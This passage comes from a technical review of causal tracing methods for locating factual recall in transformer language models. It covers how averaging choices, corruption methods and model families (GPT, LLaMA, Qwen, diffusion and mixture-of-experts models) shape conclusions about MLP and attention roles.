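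Meng and colleagues' filter also changed the prompts by adding any words that GPT-2 XL wrote before naming the object. These words can give the answer away. In the published set of 1,209 known facts, Saynova and colleagues found prompts of the form "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey" whoever the athlete is. They also found eight prompts containing the word "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", with "French" as the supposedly correct answer. An average over the set includes these cases along with genuine examples of recall.

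If the facts are filtered separately for each model, two models' averages may describe different facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. They started with the same 1,209 facts for each of their four main models, but kept only those the model completed correctly with a single token. The mean clean probability ranged from 0.45 for Dream, a diffusion model, to 0.71 for LLaMA-3-8B, an ordinary one. A difference between two models' average effects could therefore come from the facts kept, the models' confidence, or how the models recall facts.

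Park and Jo controlled for confidence by comparing facts with similar clean probabilities. The diffusion models still had lower peaks in all nine probability ranges, so confidence alone can't explain the gap. But the facts within each range could still differ between models. Meng and colleagues avoided most of this problem when they traced GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. They reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL and dropped those for which the model being traced predicted a different word. The averages for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX therefore leave out any facts that GPT-2 XL didn't know.

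### Three ways to summarise the effects

Even with a fixed set of facts, there are several ways to average. Consider restoring the same component on two invented facts:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Total effect | Indirect effect | Fractional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Fact B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Restoring the component recovers most of the lost probability for fact A and very little for fact B. Three common summaries give quite different results:

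$$\begin{aligned}
\text{raw AIE} &= \frac{0.70 + 0.01}{2} = 0.355 \\
\text{mean fractional effect} &= \frac{0.82 + 0.10}{2} \approx 0.46 \\
\text{ratio of means} &= \frac{(0.70 + 0.01)/2}{(0.85 + 0.10)/2} \approx 0.75
\end{aligned}$$

The raw AIE is the average gain in probability, here 35.5 percentage points. The mean fractional effect is the share of the loss that the component recovers on each fact, averaged over facts. The ratio of means (AIE divided by ATE) is the total probability the component recovers across all facts, divided by the total probability lost.

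Fact A dominates the raw AIE, contributing 0.70 of the 0.71 in the sum. It dominates the ratio of means as well. If $f_i$ is the fractional effect on fact $i$, then $\mathrm{IE}_i = f_i\,\mathrm{TE}_i$, and

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{IE}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{TE}_i} = \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\mathrm{TE}_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{TE}_j}$$

The ratio of means is therefore a weighted mean of the fractional effects, where each fact's weight is its share of the total probability lost to the noise. Fact A has 0.85 / 0.95, or 89%, of the weight. Only facts with high probability in the clean run can lose a lot of it, so they have the most influence.

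One could defend this weighting. If the model gives an answer a probability of only 0.12, it may be guessing, and a study of recall might reasonably give that fact less weight. But the conclusion then applies mainly to facts the model is confident about, and a reader who sees "an average over 1,000 facts" is unlikely to realise this.

Saynova and colleagues tested how much the choice between raw and fractional effects matters. In their sample for GPT-2 XL, about a third of the prompts called for exact recall of a fact, a third for shallow cues such as a Korean-sounding name, and a third for guesswork. The exact-recall prompts dominated the raw average. With fractional effects, which give every prompt the same weight, the peak at the last subject token was weaker.

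### When the denominator is small

The mean fractional effect weights all facts equally, but it is unstable when the noise hardly changes the answer's probability. For example, a third fact, C, might have a clean probability of 0.100, a corrupted probability of 0.095 and a restored probability of 0.110. The restoration adds 1.5 percentage points, but the total effect is only 0.5 points, so the fractional effect is 3. Including C raises the mean fractional effect from 0.46 to 1.31, which would mean that the component recovers more than all of the lost probability on an average fact. The ratio of means rises only from 0.75 to 0.76.

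The total effect can be negative. Saynova and colleagues found that noise made the answer more probable for 22 of the 1,209 known facts and reduced its probability by less than 40% for another 37. Many of these prompts suggested the answer without the subject's name.

When the total effect is negative, the sign of a fractional effect is ambiguous. Suppose noise raises the answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 and restoring a state brings it down to 0.11. The usual formula gives −0.01 / −0.02 = 0.5, because restoring the state moved the probability halfway back to its clean value. Saynova and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the total effect, which gives −0.5, because restoring the state made the answer less probable. Both formulas make sense, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell from the average alone which one a researcher used.

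Recent studies limit the damage from extreme ratios in different ways:

- Saynova and colleagues set all values above 1 to 1 and all values below −1 to −1. They reasoned that restoring a state should not recover more than the clean probability.
- Pradhan and Goley winsorised their results at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which means that they replaced more extreme values with the values at those percentiles. They interpreted ratios above 1 as amplification beyond the clean run.
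- Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at matched confidence.

None of these fixes is complete. Capping fact C at 1 reduces the mean from 1.31 to 0.64, but a gain of 1.5 percentage points still counts as a full recovery. Winsorising leaves some extreme values in place if more than 5% of the ratios are very high. Excluding facts with low clean probabilities does not remove cases like "the sport of ice", where the model may be very confident but the noise hides little relevant information. Filtering on the total effect would remove them, but it would also change the population that the average describes.

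When every fact has equal weight, the average still depends on how confident the model is. Park and Jo split each model's facts into thirds by clean probability and averaged the fractional effects within each third. For LLaMA-3-8B, the average peaked at 72.6% in the least confident third and 85.9% in the most confident. For LLaDA, a diffusion model, the peaks were 17.7% and 31.0%. A sample of facts that the model is more confident about would therefore tend to have a higher average fractional effect.

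### The peak of an average curve

Researchers often plot the AIE at one token group against the layer and report where the curve peaks and how high. The height of that peak can never exceed the average height of the individual facts' peaks. To see why, let $\mathrm{IE}_i(l)$ be the effect for fact $i$ at layer $l$, and let $M_i$ be the highest value on that fact's curve. By definition, $\mathrm{IE}_i(l) \le M_i$ at every layer. Averaging both sides over the facts gives

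$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IE}_i(l) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \qquad \text{for every } l$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer, so the inequality also holds at the layer where the average curve peaks. The two sides are equal there only if every fact reaches its own maximum at that layer.

The peak of the average can also be at a layer where no individual fact peaks, as in this invented example:

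| | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second fact | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Each fact has a peak of 0.60, at either layer 10 or layer 20, but the average peaks at 0.40 in layer 15. The average curve is much flatter than either of the curves it combines. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the model uses layers 10 to 20 about equally for every fact.

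Meng and colleagues reported a gap between the average of the individual peaks and the peak of the average in GPT-2 XL. This gap could arise because facts peak in different places, but sampling error could also produce one. With a finite number of noise draws, each measured curve fluctuates around its true shape. $M_i$ is the highest point on the measured curve, so it tends to include an upward fluctuation. The average of the individual peaks would therefore be somewhat too high even if all the true curves were identical. To separate the two explanations, one could choose each fact's peak layer using half of the noise draws and measure the effect at that layer using the other half.

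### Positive and negative effects that cancel

Restoring an activation sometimes makes the right answer less probable. Meng and colleagues observed this at "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, and in the average for GPT-NeoX at subject tokens before the last one. Gains on some facts can therefore cancel losses on others in the AIE. A component that raises the answer's probability by 0.30 on one fact and lowers it by 0.30 on another has an AIE of zero across the two, the same as a component that never has any effect.

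Effects can also cancel between the tokens of a single prompt. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on the task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection between components at each token, which avoided a separate run for every connection. They ranked the connections once by adding up the absolute scores, so nothing could cancel, and again by adding up the signed scores over the tokens of each prompt before taking absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Lists made by applying a single method to different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so chance variation can't account for most of the disagreement.

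Adding up scores can also inflate a component's importance, because a connection with a small effect at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. Haklay and colleagues tested this by comparing the sum of the absolute scores with the largest absolute score in each prompt, and found that the top 1% differed by 17.5%.

Absolute values prevent cancellation, which is why Park and Jo used them when they averaged gradient-based scores over facts. But absolute values also keep random errors from canceling. If a component has no real effect and its measured effect is 0.02 on half of the prompts and −0.02 on the other half, the mean is correctly zero, while the mean absolute effect is 0.02. An average of absolute effects therefore needs to be compared with the value that noise alone would produce. It also does not distinguish components that help the model from those that hinder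 it, so it is best reported next to the signed average.

The same problem arises when researchers test a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task, instead of a single activation. They often judge the circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues as evidence that a good average score can mask failures on individual inputs.

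### The mean and the median

A few large effects can produce a sizeable mean. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.70 on one fact and 0.02 on each of nine others. The mean is 0.088 and the median is 0.02. If the component instead had a modest effect of 0.088 on each of the ten facts, the mean would be the same, but the median would also be 0.088.

The median is also less sensitive to small denominators. For facts A, B and C, the median fractional effect is 0.82, and it would still be 0.82 if fact C's ratio were 300 instead of 3. The peak inequality still holds for medians, because raising some values in a list can't lower its median.

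The median can miss an effect that occurs in a large minority of facts. If restoring a component recovers the answer on 40% of facts and does nothing on the other 60%, the median effect is zero, while the mean is positive. The median is also harder to check against the probabilities from the separate runs. The mean indirect effect equals the mean restored probability minus the mean corrupted probability, but the median indirect effect generally doesn't equal the difference between the two medians.

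## Where do the average effects place factual recall?

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, restoring a hidden state in GPT-2 XL recovered much of the answer's lost probability at two places. They called these the early site, at the last subject token about a third of the way up the model, and the late site, at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. The early site was a new finding, and it led them to propose that MLP modules store facts.

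### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

Across the 1,000 prompts, the noise lowered the right answer's mean probability by 18.6 percentage points, to 8.47%. The largest average indirect effects were:

| Restored activations | Token | Layer at the peak | AIE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 or 6.5 (see below) |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
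| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token | 32 | 8.0 |

The figure for hidden states is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. The main text gives an AIE of 8.7 points at layer 15. The appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoring that state, which is about 6.5 points above the 8.47% baseline. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the windows of MLP outputs, where it matches the main text, so its figure for hidden states may be a copying error. The best single state recovers 47% of the average total effect if the main text is right, or 35% if the appendix is.

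The late site is unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from the last token. The early site, at the last subject token, is more informative because it lies before the end of the prompt and because windows of MLP outputs recovered about four times as much probability there as windows of attention outputs.

Papers describe the depth of the early site inconsistently. Layer 17 is roughly a third of the way up a 48-layer model, and Meng and colleagues call this the middle. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a paper on facts that change over time, cites the same result as evidence that recall happens in the early MLP layers.

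### What severing the modules adds

When Meng and colleagues severed the later MLP modules at the last subject token, states restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean state from a low layer therefore helps only if the MLP modules above it can process it, and most of that processing is complete by the higher layers.

Part of this pattern is inevitable, because restoring a state at a higher layer leaves fewer MLP modules above it to sever. As a control, Meng and colleagues severed the attention modules instead and found no similar transition.

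This control is poor evidence that the answer does not depend on the attention modules at the last subject token. In the restored run, those modules gather mostly corrupted information from the rest of the name anyway, so freezing them changes little. The experiment is still good evidence that the answer depends on what the MLP modules do.

### The localised-association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP modules in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject at its last token, and that each module adds some memorised properties of the subject to the hidden state. These properties would accumulate over several layers, and attention modules in the upper layers would then copy them to the last token of the prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the MLP modules would add information about Seattle at the last token of "Needle", without any input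 from the words "is in downtown".

The hypothesis is that facts are located in the MLP modules of the middle layers, at the last subject token. It builds on a 2021 proposal by Geva, Schuster and others that an MLP module works like a memory. On this view, the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ detects patterns in the module's input, and $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the information to add when each pattern occurs.

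Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store a given fact equally well. They based this on a finding by Zhao and others that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little.

### From an important activation to a stored fact

The hypothesis is about weights, but causal tracing changes only activations. An MLP module's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a large indirect effect at the early site could arise in at least three ways:

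- The weights of the MLP modules at the early site contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, as the hypothesis holds.
- Modules in lower layers supply the link, and the modules at the early site amplify it or convert it into a form that later layers can use.
- The modules at the early site only establish which thing the name refers to, and weights elsewhere supply "Seattle".

Restoring the clean MLP outputs at the last subject token would bring the answer back in all three cases, because those outputs carry something the corrupted run lacks. Severing the MLP modules can't distinguish the three cases either, because the modules are necessary in each.

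In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what the subject's hidden states contain and how the answer gets from them to the last token. They used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. To test where information moves, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. Causal tracing instead corrupts the subject's name to test which states hold the information.

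Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues then applied the model's final matrix to the hidden state of the last subject token, as if the model were making its prediction there, and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They counted a token as an attribute of the subject if it was not a common word and appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 were attributes. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP modules reduced this share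 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention modules reduced it by less than 30%.

These results favour the view that early MLP modules add facts about the subject and don't just identify it. They aren't conclusive, because a state that only identified Iron Man might still give "Marvel" a high score, and zeroing ten modules may damage the hidden state in ways unrelated to facts.

The last step of the proposed mechanism is less well supported, because the attention modules must be selecting the answer as well as moving it. Geva and colleagues looked for attention modules whose update to the last token had the model's eventual answer as its highest-scoring token, and found at least one on 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL. (MLP modules at the last token met the same test on 31.3% of prompts.) In the hidden state at the last subject token, however, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on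 average. That is in the top 2% of the vocabulary, but if attention only copied the answer, the answer should already stand out there.

Some of the link between subject and object may lie in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This check was approximate because Geva and colleagues applied the weights to the subject's token embeddings rather than to the hidden states that the heads receive during a run.

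### Replacing weights instead of activations

Replacing weights is a more direct way to find the ones that store a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, trained models on new facts, then ran the original models with the newly trained weights at selected tokens only. The original weights can't contain the cast of an invented film, so if the mixed model outputs the right actor, the replacement weights must have supplied the link between film and actor.

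Nief and colleagues argue that activation patching can't show whether a component retrieved a fact or passed it along, because an activation carries the results of everything computed before it.

They created 1,000 sets of film details for each of three datasets and wrote about ten training texts for each set. They tested versions of Llama 3, Pythia, Gemma and GPT-2 XL, and counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the trained model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except these two places gave near-zero accuracy.

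Sometimes using the new weights at just one of the two places was enough to recall the fact. In some cases that place was the actor's name, which fits the early site. In others it was the last token, even though the original weights had processed the name, so the fact must have come from weights used at the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues traced this second route to attention modules and to MLP modules in the final layers. The MLP weights had to come from a model trained on the facts in question, but the attention weights could come from a model trained on other facts in the same format.

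Causal tracing could easily misrepresent this second route. If an attention module brings the clean name to the last token and an MLP module there supplies "Seattle", restoring the attention output would bring back the answer. The trace would then show a large effect for attention, even though the MLP weights contain the fact.

With the new weights at every token except the last, GPT-2 XL performed much better than the other models, which gave almost no correct answers. GPT-2 XL, the model behind the original averages, may therefore depend less on retrieval at the last token than newer models do. However, the facts in these experiments came from additional training, and models may store facts from their original training differently.

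*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar division for facts whose answers depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. In four open-weight models, the date influenced the answer by two routes. It changed the hidden state of the last subject token, and it reached the last token of the prompt directly, where MLP modules turned it into a preference for the right answer. The two routes' contributions were additive, and both contributed on most prompts.

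In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared replacing weights with replacing activations, although they studied instruction following, not factual recall. They used pairs of Llama models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. Keeping the input fixed, they copied either the weights or the activation of one component from the instruction-trained model into the base model. They then measured how far this recovered an internal state associated with following the instruction.

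On a task that required answers in capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified MLP neurons in lower layers. Restoring the top attention heads recovered little of the behaviour, even though disabling a few of them greatly impaired it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons fed the top 20 heads. In the smallest model, copying weights had also identified about half of the neurons they found for each head.

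The heads therefore seem to collect a signal that earlier neurons produce. If factual recall works in the same way, a causal trace could peak above the layers whose weights store the fact. These experiments don't address whether factual recall does work this way.

### How many layers a fact needs

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studies how much processing the subject's tokens need before a model can answer. It uses 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, the experiment copies the subject's hidden states after one layer into all the layers above, which stops any further processing of the subject, and finds the lowest layer at which the model still answers correctly. On average, this is layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

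Next, they searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's states had to pass through. In the other layers, they substituted states from a prompt about a different subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel. The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer. The set skipped at least one layer on 33.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. On more than 80% of prompts in each model, they found a second set that also worked. The second sets were longer and ended at deeper layers.

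Hochman and colleagues call the view that models store facts in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their results conflict more with the looser claim that each fact is stored in a single layer than with the original hypothesis that properties accumulate over several layers. They also acknowledge that the models may never use the second sets in ordinary runs.

The low stopping points could mean that the subject's states already contain the answer by layer 5 or 8. They could also mean that these states only identify the subject well enough for weights at later tokens to supply the answer, as in some of the experiments with replaced weights.

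### Other GPT models and the Qwen family

Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where MLP modules at the last subject token again played a large role. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also had strong MLP effects at that token, although the peaks were at different layers.

Attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The attention weights of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX may store more of the facts, or these models may have to gather the pieces of a name within one or two layers because they have fewer layers (28 and 44, respectively) than GPT-2 XL.

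In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models, testing each on 100 CounterFact prompts it had completed correctly. The models came from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families and from DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which are LLaMA and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP modules at the last subject token generally had the largest effect. In the Qwen models and the distillations based on them, early attention modules also had large effects, which exceeded the MLP effects in the main examples.

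Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated, and the results seemed to contradict the restoration experiment:

| Model | Module with the larger early effect when restored | Fall in AIE after severing attention | Fall in AIE after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
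| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Restoring attention had a large effect in the two Qwen-based models, but severing it had almost none. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can flow through other paths when researchers block one attention layer.

The two experiments' designs may be enough to explain why their results conflict. Restoring an early attention output at the last subject token brings in clean information from the rest of the name. Severing starts from a hidden state that is already clean and freezes modules that would otherwise read mostly corrupted tokens. If early attention gathers the name and MLP modules then process it, restoring attention should have a large effect and severing it a small one.

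Choe and colleagues tested a related idea on 100 subjects with single-token names, so attention had no pieces of a name to gather. The Qwen-based models still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, which gathering pieces can't explain. But a token can attend to itself, so its attention output still carries information about the clean name. A large effect therefore need not mean that the attention weights store the fact.

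A third experiment set module outputs to zero and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early MLP modules substantially reduced this count in the GPT and LLaMA examples, and zeroing early attention modules did so in the Qwen-based ones.

The families were not uniform, however. Restoring early attention had a notable effect in GPT-2 Large, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing experiment, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP sizes, attention head counts, attention types and vocabularies, but none of these explained the differences.

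A later result weakens the contrast between Qwen and the other families. When Park and Jo traced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they found the main early effect in the MLP modules and only a secondary one in attention. The two studies used different prompts and scales, so the disagreement could have several causes. Both found that early attention matters in Qwen models, but it is unclear whether it matters more than the MLP modules do.

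### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are a useful test of why the last subject token is important. In an ordinary language model, that token is the first whose hidden states can reflect the whole name. In a diffusion model, every token can attend to every other, so the hidden states of the name's first token could also reflect the whole name.

Park and Jo nevertheless found the early site at the last subject token in both of their main diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, mostly in the MLP modules of the early-to-middle layers. LLaDA is the stronger evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site. In three further pairs of ordinary and diffusion models, five of the six models had their largest effect at the last subject token. The exception, a small diffusion model called DiffuGPT-m, peaked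 at the first subject token.

A gradient-based method and one that set MLP outputs to zero both ranked the layers of LLaDA and Dream similarly to causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. But the effects were smaller than in ordinary models. Among facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak fractional effect was 18% to 57% of LLaMA-3-8B's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's.

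Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens. Spreading recall would lower the peaks, but the corruption could also lower them. In a diffusion model, the noise affects tokens on both sides of the restored state, and all of them can pass corrupted information to its position in the next layer, whereas in an ordinary model only the earlier tokens can.

### Mixture-of-experts models

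In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has multiple MLP modules, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If restoring the experts' combined output brings back the answer, the effect may come from one expert or from several together. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

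They corrupted the subject with noise as usual but restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. They measured recovery with the logit difference. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested the choice on another 128, which guards against picking a component that did well by chance.

In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring a single expert's contribution raised it by 0.46, well above the average for the layer's other active experts, but never made the true object the model's most probable token.

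In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the chosen expert accounted for only 0.10, less than the average for other active experts. Restoring both active experts reproduced the layer's effect, and exceeded the effect of restoring randomly chosen pairs by 0.30. The effect therefore could not be traced to one expert, even at the token where the model makes its prediction. Lu and colleagues do not take either result as evidence of where the models store facts.

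## How much does the result depend on the corruption, the metric and the window?

Meng and colleagues found the early site by adding Gaussian noise to the subject, measuring the probability of the right answer and restoring ten layers at a time. Changing any of these choices changes what the experiment tests, so two researchers can average over the same facts and get different results without either making a mistake. The last subject token stays important when researchers change the form of the noise. But the peak in the middle MLP modules is much lower when they swap in another subject instead of adding noise, and some alternatives give earlier subject tokens a larger role.

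### Noise or a different subject

Researchers can corrupt the subject "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of its tokens or by replacing it with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda call the second method symmetric token replacement.

The two corruptions remove different information. Noise can hide both which landmark the prompt names and that it is a landmark. After a replacement, the prompt still names a famous European landmark, so restoring a state changes the answer only if that state differs between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about the country each leads. A component that only detects a political leader does the same thing in both runs, so restoring it has no effect, but restoring it after noise could change the answer.

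To compare the methods, Zhang and Nanda took 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair was about the sports played by Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL was more confident about these facts than about those in the original sample, giving the right token an average probability of 49.0% compared with 27.0%.

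They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. The effect peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but this peak did not stand out with replacement, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They ignored large effects in the first three layers because GPT-2's first MLP module strongly affects its output on any task. GPT-2 Large showed a similar contrast between noise and replacement.

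Noise sometimes gives the lower peak. When Zhang and Nanda traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as high as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly equal peaks, so no fixed factor converts one kind of result into the other.

The lower peak for facts could have at least two benign explanations. Two athletes or two landmarks have much in common, so replacing one with the other leaves less information to restore. The replacement also introduces a competing answer, so even if the restored MLP outputs point to baseball, the rest of the corrupted run still points to football.

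### Whether noise breaks the model

A third possibility is that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Zhang and Nanda suspect this because such noise never occurs in training. Their evidence comes from testing GPT-2 small on prompts where it must work out that John, whose name appears twice, gave the milk to Mary.

They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and examined the name mover heads. On 500 clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After the replacement, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles swapped. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. The noise removed the information about which name was repeated, but it also changed how the heads worked.

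Next, they restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. On a scale where 0 is the logit difference in the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery, this raised the score to 1.04 after a replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. With noise, one head in the first layer that normally helps detect the repetition appeared to harm the answer.

Zhang and Nanda describe this evidence as tentative, and none of it concerns facts. They recommend replacement where possible, but they don't claim that noise gives illusory or inflated results. This caution seems right, because a higher peak could just mean that noise removes more information about the subject.

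Replacement requires a second subject with the same number of tokens, and the result depends on which one the researcher picks. Replacing the Space Needle with another Seattle landmark would leave the right answer unchanged, so there would be almost nothing to restore. Using a person's name would remove far more than the Space Needle's location.

The result also depends on which tokens are corrupted. In the name task, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first mention of each name, nearly every combination of corruption and metric revealed all three.

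### Variations on the noise

Meng and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the details of the noise. They tried four changes to their standard noise, which had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings ($3\sigma$):

- With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise barely affected the answer, which left too small a total effect for them to make out indirect effects.
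- With uniform noise between $-3\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, the effects were smaller but still large enough to trace. This is partly because the noise was weaker: its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, or about $1.7\sigma$.
- With noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, the effects were again smaller but large enough to trace.
- With noise on the token after the subject as well, the effects were somewhat smaller but still concentrated at the last subject token.

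The fourth test rules out the possibility that the last subject token matters because it is normally also the last corrupted token, and so lies on the boundary between noisy and clean embeddings. Moving the boundary one token to the right did not move the early site.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that causal tracing with noise is highly sensitive to the noise level, because a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. The noise therefore has to be strong, but strong noise is more likely to put the model in an abnormal state.

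Even noise labeled "$3\sigma$" can differ in strength between studies, because researchers calculate $\sigma$ differently. Meng and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the tokens in a body of text, so common tokens counted more. Lu and colleagues used the standard deviation of the embedding matrix, in which every token in the vocabulary counts once.

All four of Meng and colleagues' tests used some form of noise, so they can't show whether replacement would have given the same result. Much of the later work has the same limit. Choe and colleagues, and Park and Jo, followed the original tracing procedure when they extended it to other models. The agreement they found at the last subject token shows that the result holds for more models, but not that it holds for other corruptions. Lu and colleagues found that the main pattern held when they varied the strength of the noise and kept their chosen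 layer and expert fixed, but they traced only the last token of the prompt.

### A fitted constant instead of noise

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that overwriting part of a model can harm its answer. It can delete information about the input, and it can insert false or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. A researcher who wants to know how important the original information was should measure only the harm from deletion.

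Their solution is to overwrite the component with the constant that does the least harm. Let $g(a)$ be the model's average loss (its error relative to its own normal predictions) when the constant $a$ replaces the component on every input. The optimal constant $a^*$ minimises $g$. Now consider any other method that draws a replacement value $A$ without regard to the input. Its average loss is the average of $g(A)$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

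$$g(a^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big]$$

Replacing a component's value with zero, with its value on a random other prompt, or with the optimal constant deletes everything the component held about the input, so any difference in loss between these methods must come from spoofing. For a typical component in the name task, the optimal constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero and 17.7% as much as the value from a random prompt. Spoofing therefore caused most of the loss under those other two methods.

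Gaussian noise does not fully delete the subject, because it is added to the original embedding. Li and Janson compared noise with their own method, which replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant, on GPT-2 XL. Using facts from Meng and colleagues and a later dataset, they fitted the constant on 60% of the facts and tested both methods on the rest. Noise reduced the right answer's mean probability from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constant reduced it to 8.7%.

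They scored each component by the share of the lost probability that restoring it recovered:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; P - P_{\text{restored}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[P] - \mathbb{E}[P_*]}$$

Here $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{\text{restored}}$ are the answer's probabilities in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Because of the maximum in the numerator, raising the probability above its clean value does not increase a component's score. Negative scores count as zero.

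| Restored outputs (windows of five layers) | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token, average of windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

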